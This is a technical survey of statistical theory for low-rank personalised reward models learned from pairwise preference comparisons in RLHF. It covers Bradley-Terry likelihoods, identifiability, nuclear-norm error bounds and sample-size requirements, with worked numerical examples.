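# Statistical guarantees for learning low-rank personalised reward models from preference data

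## How a low-rank personalised reward model is built

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to each response a language model might give to a prompt, with higher numbers for responses that people like better. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a language model on human judgements. Annotators pick the response they prefer from two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to many of these preference comparisons, then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce responses with high reward. A low-rank personalised reward model gives each user their own reward function but builds all of these functions from a few shared parts, so one user's comparisons help to estimate another user's reward.

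Errors in the reward matter because policy training can enlarge them. The usual training objective rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for drifting from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ grows as the penalty weakens. With $\beta = 5$, a reward gap of 0.2 between two responses shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 2.7.

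### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons contain no scores, so fitting a reward requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Almost all work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$, it sets

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Developers estimate $r$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

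Real choices need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit then approaches the closest available Bradley-Terry model. Closeness means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. The fitted model therefore depends on which pairs were collected.

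### Why one pooled reward fails

The standard approach is to pool all annotators' comparisons and fit one reward. Pooling would be harmless if annotators differed only by random error. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons that both crowdworkers and screened experts had labelled. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual items, yet their labels produced the same ranking of six language models, so matching aggregate results are poor evidence that people agree.

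If comparisons are unlimited and each response can receive any reward, Halpern and colleagues show that a pooled reward fitted to such disagreement ranks responses by their Borda score. This quantity from voting theory is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking follows because, at the optimum, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate, and the predicted rate always rises with the reward.

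*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which pooling preferences hides the differences between two groups. Half the population assigns rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 1/2 and 1. When comparing A with B, the first half chooses A 62% of the time and the second half 38%, so the pooled rate is exactly 50%. The same happens for the other pairs, so the pooled reward is equal for all three responses. With a separate reward for each group, a system could choose B, which gives everyone 1/2, or give A to the first group and C to the second. Zhong and colleagues want a single collective policy rather than a personalised one, but both require the separate rewards first.

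Pooled learning also gives too little weight to minorities with strong preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) attributes this to the Borda score, which compresses very high and very low utilities. In its example, the underweighted group is low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. A pooled reward does not reliably identify the examples where annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar reward gaps between responses whether annotators agreed or disagreed.

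### The factorised reward and its likelihood

Learning a separate reward model for each user would take far more data than users supply. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes each prompt and response by 4,096 features. In its split of PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, a user contributes fewer than four training examples on average, which is too few to estimate a weight for every feature.

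The low-rank model puts structure between the two extremes. Let $e(x,y)$ be a vector of $d$ features, usually the last internal representation in a pretrained reward model whose parameters stay frozen. User $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_i .$$

The shared basis $V$ is a $d \times k$ matrix whose columns are reward directions common to all users. The user weights $w_i$ are $k$ numbers that record how much user $i$ cares about each direction, and the user's reward direction is $\theta_i = V w_i$. Placing the $\theta_i$ for all $N$ users side by side gives a $d \times N$ matrix of rank at most $k$, which is why the model is called "low-rank". With $d = 4{,}096$ features, $N = 1{,}000$ users and $k = 8$, separate models for each user have about 4.1 million parameters in total, while the factorised model has about 41,000.

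Some versions replace $V^\top e(x,y)$ with a more general function. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows any function from a chosen class that outputs $k$ numbers, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to produce them. The per-user part is linear in both.

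Suppose each user makes $n$ comparisons. For comparison $j$ of user $i$, let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The joint log-likelihood is

$$\ell(V, w_1, \dots, w_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\Delta_{ij}^\top V w_i\big).$$

Joint maximum likelihood chooses the basis $V$ and all the weights $w_i$ together to maximise the likelihood. When users have made different numbers of comparisons, Bose and colleagues average within each user first, so that every user counts equally. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, pool the comparisons, so users with more data have more influence. If $V$ is fixed, finding each $w_i$ is ordinary logistic regression. Finding $V$ and the weights together is harder because the likelihood depends on their product and can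 have many local optima.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two features, detail and formality, and one shared direction, $V = (0.8, 0.6)^\top$. Three users, Ada, Ben and Cleo, have weights 2, 1 and −1 on that direction. In one comparison, the first response has one unit more detail than the second and is otherwise the same, so the feature difference is $(1, 0)$. In another, the first response is one unit more formal, so the difference is $(0, 1)$.

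| User | Weight | Reward direction | Chance of choosing the more detailed response | Chance of choosing the more formal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | (1.6, 1.2) | σ(1.6) = 83% | σ(1.2) = 77% |
| Ben | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | σ(0.8) = 69% | σ(0.6) = 65% |
| Cleo | −1 | (−0.8, −0.6) | σ(−0.8) = 31% | σ(−0.6) = 35% |

A pooled model would give everyone a 61% chance of choosing detail, which is too low for Ada and too high for Cleo, whose chance is below 50%.

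Now suppose that Ben has never judged a pair that differs in formality. A separate model for Ben could not determine his taste for formality. With a shared direction, Ben's log-odds on detail and formality must have the same ratio as Ada's, which are 1.6 and 1.2, or 4 to 3. Ben's log-odds on detail are 0.8, so on formality they must be 0.6, which gives the 65% in the table.

Choices arrive one at a time and not as percentages. Say that Ada picked the more detailed response and then the more formal one, Ben picked the more detailed one, and Cleo picked the less detailed one. The log-likelihood at the true parameters is

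$$\log\sigma(1.6) + \log\sigma(1.2) + \log\sigma(0.8) + \log\sigma(0.8) \approx -1.19 .$$

Giving all three users a weight of 1 lowers the log-likelihood to −2.35. Cleo accounts for 0.80 of that drop and Ada for the other 0.36. The true parameters don't maximise the log-likelihood either. Doubling every true weight raises it to −0.49, and scaling the weights up more always raises it further, because the model already predicts all four choices correctly. This often happens with small samples, so Park et al. and Zhong et al. bound the length of each $w_i$, while other estimators penalise large values.

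### What the comparisons can and cannot determine

Even unlimited data would leave $V$ and $w_i$ partly open. Take any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $R$, replace $V$ by $VR$ and replace each $w_i$ by $R^{-1}w_i$. Then

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_i) = V w_i ,$$

and no prediction changes. In the example, a basis of $(-1.6, -1.2)$ with weights −1, −0.5 and 0.5 describes exactly the same three people. Cleo's negative weight therefore means nothing by itself, though it does mean something that her weight and Ada's have opposite signs.

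At best, then, comparisons identify each user's direction $\theta_i$ and the column space of $V$, but not the individual columns, so labelling a column "politeness" or "brevity" is unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable $R$ can give a column any cosine with a concept direction, and they interpret only the products. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a model close to the $k = 1$ case, in which one common reward is multiplied by a factor for each expert. It proves that the data determine the reward only up to a shift and a non-zero multiple. The multiple may be negative, so when two groups of experts have opposite preferences, the comparisons alone cannot determine which group follows the reward and which reverses it.

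Estimators use conventions to narrow the choice of factors. Zhong and colleagues require the columns of $V$ to be orthonormal, which leaves only rotations and reflections. Shenfeld and colleagues found that one of the two factors tended to grow very large in training, so they added a penalty on the size of the user weights $w_i$. Strictly, the base functions need a limit too, because shrinking $w_i$ and enlarging the base functions to match gives the same reward at a lower penalty.

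A constant added to the reward also has no effect on comparisons, because it cancels in every difference. The same is true of any amount that depends only on the prompt, since both responses share the prompt, and this amount can differ from user to user. Comparisons therefore cannot show that Ada enjoys a given response more than Ben does. This does not affect predictions of one user's choices, but it matters when combining users' rewards. Zhong and colleagues note that a different constant can change which collective policy maximises welfare.

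*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) observes that the Bradley-Terry model fixes the amount of noise in choices, and that the scale of the reward cannot be identified if the noise can also vary. A long $\theta_i$ may therefore belong to a user with strong preferences or to one who chooses very consistently.

Learning the identifiable part from data requires two further conditions. The first is coverage, which means that the feature differences must vary in every direction that has to be learned. If the two responses in every comparison are equally formal, we cannot learn how much people value formality. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that rewards are comparable only between items or features that training comparisons connect. With features, comparisons can identify the parameters even when the compared items fall into disconnected groups, because all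 items share the same parameters. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) gives a rank condition under which this holds. Models trained on PRISM need to use features in this way, because no two of its participants rated the same item.

The other condition is user diversity, which means that the users' weights must together span all $k$ directions. This is usually measured by the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$. Ada, Ben and Cleo all lie on one line. If there were a second shared direction and all three gave it zero weight, it could not be learned from their choices. Users can be diverse in this sense even if some pairs of them agree.

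### Signed weights and weights that sum to one

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, restricts each user's weights to the probability simplex, meaning that they are non-negative and sum to one. This keeps the weights bounded and lets them be read as shares. The drawback is clearest at $k = 1$, where the only permitted weight is 1. Every user then has the same reward, $e(x,y)^\top V$, so the personalised model is identical to the pooled one. No choice of $V$ can represent both Ada and Cleo in this case, although a single column would be enough if the weights could be negative.

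An extra column can make up for the simplex constraint. If the basis contains $v$ and $-v$, weights $a$ and $1-a$ give the reward direction $(2a-1)v$, which runs from $-v$ to $v$ as $a$ goes from 0 to 1. In general, $k$ columns with simplex weights can represent only the points between those columns, a region of at most $k-1$ dimensions, while signed weights reach the whole $k$-dimensional space. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial users with known, often opposed tastes. At $k = 1$, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices correctly, and their signed-weight estimator predicted 89%. LoRe reached 89% with two columns.

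The restriction does not fully remove the ambiguity about the columns, either. If every user lies strictly between the columns, the columns can be moved outwards within the same flat region and still represent every user, with different weights.

Eldagla and colleagues also split the signed weights into a population part and a personal part, $w_i = \bar w + \delta_i$. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero turns the fitted model into a single shared reward, and the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much personalisation contributed.

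### Measures of error

Because the columns of $V$ are arbitrary, subtracting an estimated basis from the true one is pointless. Theorists compare the spaces instead. For bases $\hat V$ and $V$ with orthonormal columns, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, use the subspace distance

$$\mathrm{dist}(\hat V, V) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\big\|\hat V \hat V^\top - V V^\top\big\|_F ,$$

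where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is zero when the spaces coincide and $\sqrt{k}$ when they are perpendicular. For $k = 1$ it is the sine of the angle between the two lines. An estimate of $(1, 0)$ for the true direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ has distance 0.6.

Even with a good basis, a user's estimated reward can be wrong if their weights are wrong, so a second measure is needed for each user's reward. The error in reward differences is the average of $\big(\Delta^\top(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)\big)^2$ over comparisons, and adding a constant to the reward does not change it. Zhong and colleagues bound its square root, averaging over the comparisons that the user actually made. Suppose the estimate for Ben is $(0.8, 0)$ when the truth is $(0.8, 0.6)$. If half his comparisons vary detail and half vary formality, the error is 0.18. If they all vary detail, the error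 is zero even though the estimate is wrong, because his comparisons do not cover formality.

Neither measure can be computed for real people, because their true rewards are unknown. Experiments with real annotators instead use held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher estimated reward. Its ceiling is below 100%, since even Ben's exact reward predicts his choice on the detail comparison only 69% of the time. Accuracy also does not reflect the size of reward gaps, and errors in the data can distort it. For example, a formatting fault in LoRe's released preprocessing inflated that method's accuracy figures.

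The value gap measures what the user finally loses. Let $J(\pi; r_i)$ be the average true reward that user $i$ receives from policy $\pi$. The gap is

$$J(\pi_i^{\text{target}}; r_i) - J(\hat\pi_i; r_i),$$

where $\hat\pi_i$ is the policy trained on the estimated reward and the target is typically the best policy for the true one. If a pooled reward leads the policy to give Cleo the more detailed of two otherwise equal responses, she loses 0.8. A small error in reward differences does not guarantee a small value gap. The policy may favour kinds of response that the comparisons hardly covered, and there the estimate can be far off. Theorems about the value gap therefore include a factor for the mismatch between the comparison data and the responses of the target policy.

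### Two meanings of "initialisation"

Papers on this subject use "initialisation" for two unrelated things, and Liu and colleagues use it for both. Their method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small low-rank correction to them. In their theory, the "initial" parameters are the frozen ones. In the notation of the linear model,

$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + V w_i ,$$

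where $\theta_0$ might come from a base reward model, one already trained on pooled preferences. These are reference parameters. They never move, and they change which sets of users the model can represent. Suppose one user's direction is $(1, 1)$ and another's is $(1, -1)$. With $\theta_0 = 0$ and $k = 1$, no basis fits both, since neither direction is a multiple of the other. With $\theta_0 = (1, 0)$, the single column $(0, 1)$ fits them exactly, with weights 1 and −1. A good reference removes what the users have in common, and the correction has to describe only their differences.

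A base reward model can also be used without changing this set. It may supply the features $e(x,y)$ with no offset $\theta_0$ in the reward, as in LoRe. LoRe's code also has an optional penalty that pulls the basis towards the pretrained reward direction without ruling out any solutions.

The other meaning is the starting values of $V$ and $w_i$, from which the optimiser begins. Liu and colleagues compare three choices in their experiments. The first sets the shared matrix to zero and draws the personal matrices at random. The second begins by training a single common correction on everybody's data for two of the three training epochs (passes through the data), and the third does the same for only 0.3 of an epoch. All three then optimise the same objective over the same set of reward functions. An optimiser that always found the global maximum would reach the same likelihood from each, so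 any difference in the fit comes from the search.

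## Theorems for tables of users and items

The first guarantees for low-rank preferences came from research on recommendation, in which many users each compare a few items from a fixed catalogue, such as films or jokes. Researchers call this problem collaborative ranking. It involves no text features. The unknown is a table $S$ with a row for each of the $N$ users and a column for each of $M$ items, and the entry $S_{ij}$ is user $i$'s reward, or score, for item $j$. The Bradley-Terry model turns score differences within a row into choice probabilities, as before. If the table has rank $k$, then

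$$S_{ij} = w_i^\top b_j ,$$

where $w_i$ holds the user's $k$ weights and $b_j$ holds $k$ numbers for the item, which also have to be learned.

An $N \times M$ table of rank $k$ has $k(N+M-k)$ free parameters. With 10,000 users, 1,000 items and rank 5, the table has 10 million entries but only about 55,000 free parameters. The theorems below show that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the number of free parameters.

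### The nuclear norm

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preference Completion* that fitting a table under a limit on its rank is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. The problem is hard partly because low-rank tables do not form a convex set, since the average of two tables of rank 1 usually has rank 2. The early papers therefore replace the rank with the nuclear norm.

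The singular value decomposition splits a table $S$ into patterns of rank 1. The singular values are the sizes of these patterns, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. The nuclear norm $\|S\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. For example, if two users both have the scores (1, 1, −1, −1) for four items, the only non-zero singular value is 2.83, which is also the nuclear norm. If the second user has the scores (1, −1, 1, −1) instead, both singular values are 2 and the nuclear norm is 4. Every score has size 1 in both tables, but the table with two patterns has the larger norm.

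The estimator minimises

$$-\frac{1}{nN}\,\ell(S) + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{NM}}\,\|S\|_* ,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of all $nN$ comparisons and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The negative log-likelihood is convex in the entries of $S$, and so is every norm. Their sum is therefore convex, and any local minimum is a global one, which is not true when the likelihood is written in terms of $w_i$ and $b_j$.

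The penalty favours low rank because it grows at the same rate with every singular value, however small. Each step of the algorithm in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) subtracts a fixed amount from all the singular values and sets any that would become negative to zero. This removes weak patterns, which are often noise, and slightly shrinks strong ones.

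The drawback is the amount of computation a full table requires. Methods that work on the two factors, such as alternating minimisation, need less, but the error bounds for the convex problem do not show that these methods find a good solution. Negahban and colleagues left that question open, and *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) later proved fast convergence for a factorised method.

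### An error bound in full

Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, proved the first error bound for the penalised estimator. Let $D = (N+M)/2$. In the units used here, their assumptions are:

- Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The user and the two items in each comparison are independent, uniform random draws, so $n$ is an average number of comparisons per user.
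- Each user's scores sum to zero, which removes the arbitrary constant, and no score is larger than $\alpha$ in absolute value. The estimate must obey the same limits. The root-mean-square score is at most 1.
- The total number of comparisons $nN$ is below $D^2\log D$.

Set $\lambda = 32\sqrt{D\log D/(nN)}$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2/D^2$,

$$\frac{\|\hat S - S\|_F}{\sqrt{NM}} \;\le\; c\,\max\!\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{1}{\psi(2\alpha)}\Big)\,\max\!\big(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\tau_k}\,\big), \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\,D\log D}{nN}} .$$

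The left side is the root-mean-square error over the whole table, and $c$ is a fixed constant. The term $\tau_k$ is the sum of the singular values of $S$ beyond the $k$-th, divided by $\sqrt{NM}$. If the table has rank exactly $k$, this term is zero and the error is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

The function $\psi(t) = e^t/(1+e^t)^2$ is the variance of a choice whose log-odds are $t$. It appears because near-certain choices provide little information about the size of a reward gap. For example, log-odds of 6 and of 8 both produce the same choice more than 99% of the time. The factor $1/\psi(2\alpha)$ is 9.5 when $\alpha = 1$ and about 405 when $\alpha = 3$.

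Lu and Negahban explain that the limit on scores rules out tables with isolated spikes, such as one that is zero everywhere except for one positive and one negative entry in a single row. A random sample of comparisons would probably miss both entries, so no method could recover them.

### How the proof works

Let $\Delta$ be the error table $\hat S - S$ divided by $\sqrt{NM}$, so that $\|\Delta\|_F$ is the root-mean-square error. The estimate minimises the penalised loss, so its penalised loss is no higher than that of the true table. The proof turns this inequality into a bound on $\Delta$ in three steps.

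The first step shows that the loss curves upwards around the true matrix. If the error $\Delta$ is spread over many entries, a random sample of comparisons detects it, and the curvature adds at least a multiple of $\psi(2\alpha)\|\Delta\|_F^2$ to the loss. Errors concentrated in a few entries need a separate argument, which produces the $\alpha$ in the bound.

Next comes the noise. At the true table, the gradient of the loss is an average of $nN$ independent random matrices with mean zero. A concentration inequality for random matrices shows that its largest singular value is at most of order $\sqrt{D\log D/(nN)}$, and $\lambda$ is large enough to dominate it. The noise can therefore lower the loss by at most a multiple of $\lambda\|\Delta\|_*$. Together, these steps give

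$$\psi(2\alpha)\,\|\Delta\|_F^2 \;\lesssim\; \lambda\,\|\Delta\|_* ,$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors.

The last step uses the fact that the true table has rank $k$. In general, $\|\Delta\|_*$ can be much larger than $\|\Delta\|_F$. Here, however, the error $\Delta$ splits into a part of rank at most $2k$ and a remainder, and the penalty keeps the remainder's nuclear norm to at most three times that of the low-rank part. This implies $\|\Delta\|_* \le 4\sqrt{2k}\,\|\Delta\|_F$. Substituting this bound and dividing by $\|\Delta\|_F$ gives an error of order $\sqrt{k}\,\lambda/\psi(2\alpha)$, as the theorem states.

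### Comparisons per user

To keep $\varepsilon$ fixed, the number of comparisons per user must grow in proportion to $k(1+M/N)\log D$. The table applies this scaling to 1,000 items and rank 5. A separate model for each user would have 999 free scores.

| Users | Free numbers per user | Comparisons per user for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 174 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 27 |

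With few users, each one has to supply much of the information about the items. Once users far outnumber items, recruiting more of them barely reduces the number of comparisons needed from each, because every new user has five weights of their own to estimate. The slight rise in the last row comes from the logarithm. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

These figures are useful for scaling but not for planning a study, because the constant in the proof is 1,024. With 10,000 users and $\alpha = 1$, the theorem applies to at most about 26,000 comparisons per user. Even with that many, the bound on the error is about 290, while the true scores have a root-mean-square size of at most 1.

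Simulations suggest that the bound's rate is right but its constant is far too pessimistic. Lu and Negahban generated square tables of rank 4 with 100 to 250 users. When they plotted the squared error against $nN/(kD\log D)$, the curves for different table sizes nearly coincided and fell in inverse proportion to the sample size.

### Predicting choices without recovering the scores

Park and colleagues (2015) bound a different quantity, the expected loss on a random comparison. Their estimator requires $\|S\|_* \le \sqrt{\rho NM}$, where $\rho$ is roughly proportional to the rank. Compared with the best table within this limit, its extra loss is on average at most

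$$C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,(N+M)}{nN}}\;\log(N+M) .$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and sampling can be uneven as long as no combination of user and item appears more than $\kappa$ times as often as the average. The factor $1/\psi(2\alpha)$ is absent because a large error in the score may hardly affect the prediction, as when log-odds of 8 are mistaken for log-odds of 6. But the guarantee is weaker in that it does not ensure that the scores are correct, and the extra loss falls only as $1/\sqrt{nN}$, while Lu and Negahban's squared error falls as $1/(nN)$.

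Park and colleagues also tested a factorised version of their method on Netflix film ratings, scoring its top ten recommendations on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 20 ratings per user, a single ranking for everybody scored 0.76 and personalised rankings scored 0.71. The two tied at 50 ratings, and at 100 personalised rankings led by 0.80 to 0.77. Negahban and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of jokes, where a single shared ranking was best for the smallest samples. Low rank reduces the data each user must supply, but a single shared ranking still works better when each user supplies too little.

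### Lower bounds

A minimax lower bound means that, for any estimator, some table in the permitted class leads to at least a certain error. The usual proof constructs many tables that differ substantially but produce almost the same distribution of choices, so no estimator can reliably tell which one generated the data.

For prediction, Park and colleagues prove that the worst-case extra loss is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\rho(N+M)/(nN)}$, up to a fixed ceiling. This matches their upper bound except for a logarithm. They conclude that about $k(1+M/N)$ comparisons per user are necessary and that $k(1+M/N)\log^2(N+M)$ are enough. The logarithmic factor is large at realistic sizes, however. For 10,000 users, 1,000 items and rank 5, the two figures are 5.5 and 476 comparisons per user, ignoring constants.

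This lower bound is compatible with Lu and Negahban's faster rate because the bound applies to a larger class of tables. Park and colleagues limit the nuclear norm but not the rank, and the rank of the difficult tables in their proof increases with the sample size.

Negahban and colleagues prove a lower bound for recovering a table of rank $k$. When all pairs of items are equally likely and the sample is large enough, the worst-case root-mean-square error of any estimator is at least a constant times

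$$e^{-\alpha}\sqrt{k/n} .$$

Their own estimator achieves, up to a constant and a term that they attribute to the proof technique,

$$\Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{\psi(2\alpha)}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{k\,\max(N,M)\,\log(N+M)}{nN}} .$$

If there are at least as many users as items, the second square root is $\sqrt{k\log(N+M)/n}$, and the rates match except for the logarithm. If there are more items than users, a further gap of $\sqrt{M/N}$ remains.

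The bounds differ much more in their dependence on $\alpha$. The upper bound grows roughly as $e^{2\alpha}$ and the lower bound shrinks as $e^{-\alpha}$, so at $\alpha = 5$ they differ by a factor of more than 3 million. Negahban and colleagues consider the exponential growth a weakness of the analysis, because the error in their simulations grew at most linearly with $\alpha$.

### Choices from larger sets

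Shops usually observe which item a customer picked from a display. In *Revealed Preference at Scale*, Kallus and Udell (2016) study users who choose one item from a random set of up to $s$ items. Their error bound depends on rank and table size in the same way as Lu and Negahban's, but has an extra factor of $s^{3/2}$. Taken literally, this factor means that sets of ten would require 1,000 times as many choices for the same error guarantee. The proof supports the bound as printed only if the limit on scores is at least 1, so a smaller limit should be rounded up to 1.

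Kallus and Udell prove no lower bound, and the extra factor is probably an artifact of their proof. For single choices, Negahban and colleagues obtain upper and lower bounds that do not depend on $s$. However, they make the unrealistic assumption that a set may contain the same item twice, which Kallus and Udell avoid. In Kallus and Udell's simulations, with sets of ten, the error depended on the number of choices per user and barely on the size of the table.

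*Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu, 2015) proved matching upper and lower bounds for rankings. In the later analysis by Negahban and colleagues, ranking $s$ items reduces the number of rankings needed by a factor of about $s$, while picking a favourite from a larger set brings no essential gain.

### Unequal coverage of items

Uniform sampling also assumes that any two items might be compared, but a shop would not ask anyone to choose between a car and a watch. Negahban and colleagues therefore let some pairs be more likely than others and treat the items as a network, with links between the pairs that users compare. The network's connectivity is the table version of coverage. The network is well connected if comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs. If each item is compared only with its neighbours in a long line, small errors can build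 up along the line, and the bound on the root-mean-square error is about $\sqrt{M}$ times as large.

Fitting groups of items together can improve the estimates even when there are no links between the groups, because a user's choices among cars, for example, carry information about the weights that also determine their taste in watches. For $G$ equal groups, the theory predicts that fitting them together divides the squared error by about $G$, compared with fitting each group separately. The gain in simulations was smaller.

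### From average error to individual scores

The average error can be small even when the errors for a few users are large. If every score is wrong by 1 for one user in a hundred and all other scores are exact, the root-mean-square error is only 0.1. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, address this by bounding the largest error in the table. They fit the table of choice probabilities by least squares with a nuclear-norm penalty, because the usual proof technique fails for penalised maximum likelihood. A correction step then gives measures of uncertainty for each user's scores and rankings.

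### Why a table cannot score new responses

Tables remain useful when the same items recur. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), for example, uses sparse comparisons to estimate a table with one entry for each pair of task and language model, and bounds the error of every entry. For a reward model, however, an item is a prompt together with a response, and Bose and colleagues note that the number of possible items grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are more than $10^{450}$ sequences of 100 tokens.

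The sample-size formulas fail in this setting. Suppose that no response appears in more than one comparison. Each user's $n$ comparisons then add $2n$ columns to the table, so $M/N = 2n$, and the requirement of about $k(1+M/N)$ comparisons per user becomes $k(1+2n)$, which is larger than $n$ for every $n$. Collecting more data adds unknowns faster than it adds information, and other users' comparisons provide no information about a column that only one user has judged.

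Even a perfectly estimated table would have no column for a response the language model has just written, and policy training requires scores for those new responses. Bose and colleagues therefore compute the $k$ numbers for each item from its text features, so the amount to be learned no longer grows with the number of responses.

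## Theorems for rewards that share an exact low-rank structure

With text features, the unknown is the $d \times N$ matrix $\Theta$ whose columns are the users' reward directions $\theta_i$, rather than a table of scores. The simplest theory assumes that $\Theta = VW$ exactly, where the columns of $W$ are the user weights $w_i$, so every user's true reward lies in the shared space. Liu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding fixed reference parameters and requiring only that the correction to them be approximately low-rank.

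### The rate for a single user

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive the error of a model fitted to one user's comparisons alone. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is linear in $d$ known features. Feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the reward direction has length at most $B$, so all rewards lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, where $\alpha = LB$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood estimate within these limits satisfies

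$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\Delta_j^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)\big)^2}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\psi(2\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the comparisons the user made. $C$ is a constant, and $\psi(2\alpha)$ is again the variance of a choice whose log-odds are $2\alpha$. (The lemma prints $\psi(\alpha)$, but two feature vectors of length $L$ can differ by $2L$, and the paper's corresponding theorem for rankings has $2\alpha$.)

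With 4,096 features and $\alpha = 1$, the bound falls below 1 only after about 370,000 comparisons, even if $C$ is 1. A better analysis could improve the constants but not the dependence on $d$, because Zhu and colleagues prove that, for more than six features and enough data, every method has a value gap of at least order $\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem. Learning from fewer comparisons therefore requires a further assumption, such as a shared basis.

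### What sharing could save

In the earlier example with $d = 4{,}096$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $k = 8$, the shared model has 40,768 parameters instead of 4,096,000. The basis accounts for 32,768 of them and the user weights for 8,000. This comes to about 41 parameters per user, of which eight are the user's own weights and about 33 are the user's share of the basis.

If the squared error were proportional to the number of parameters per user, sharing the basis would cut the comparisons needed by a factor of 100. As with tables, adding users would shrink each user's share of the basis, but each user would still have eight weights.

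### The theorem for linear features

Zhong and colleagues bound the error of joint maximum likelihood for this model. Their assumptions are:

- The basis $V$ has orthonormal columns, and the lengths of the user weights are all of the same order.
- The weights satisfy a user diversity condition, so that no shared direction is much harder to learn than another.
- Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the distribution of comparisons. All $d$ of its eigenvalues lie between two positive constants. This is the coverage condition.
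- The number of comparisons per user, $n$, is much larger than $d + \log(N/\delta)$.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every user's estimate satisfies

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\Delta_{ij}^\top(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)\big)^2}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(k^2+\frac{d\,k^2\log d}{N}+\log\frac N\delta\Big)} .$$

If users have made different numbers of comparisons, $n$ is the smallest of these numbers, so one user with little data weakens the guarantee for everyone.

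The table compares the parameter count with $k^2 + dk^2\log d/N$, the main part of the bound. For separate models, the number to compare with both columns is 4,096.

| Users | Parameters per user | Main part of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 336 | 21,868 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 2,244 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 282 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 86 |

Ignoring constants, the proved gain with 1,000 users is a factor of 1.8, not 100. With fewer than about 540 users, the bound is worse than the one for separate models.

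The condition on $n$ is a more serious limitation. With 4,096 features, the theorem covers only users who have each made many more than 4,096 comparisons, but a user in LoRe's split of PRISM contributes fewer than four. The theorem describes how sharing improves estimates that are already reasonable, but help is most needed in personalisation when the estimates are poor.

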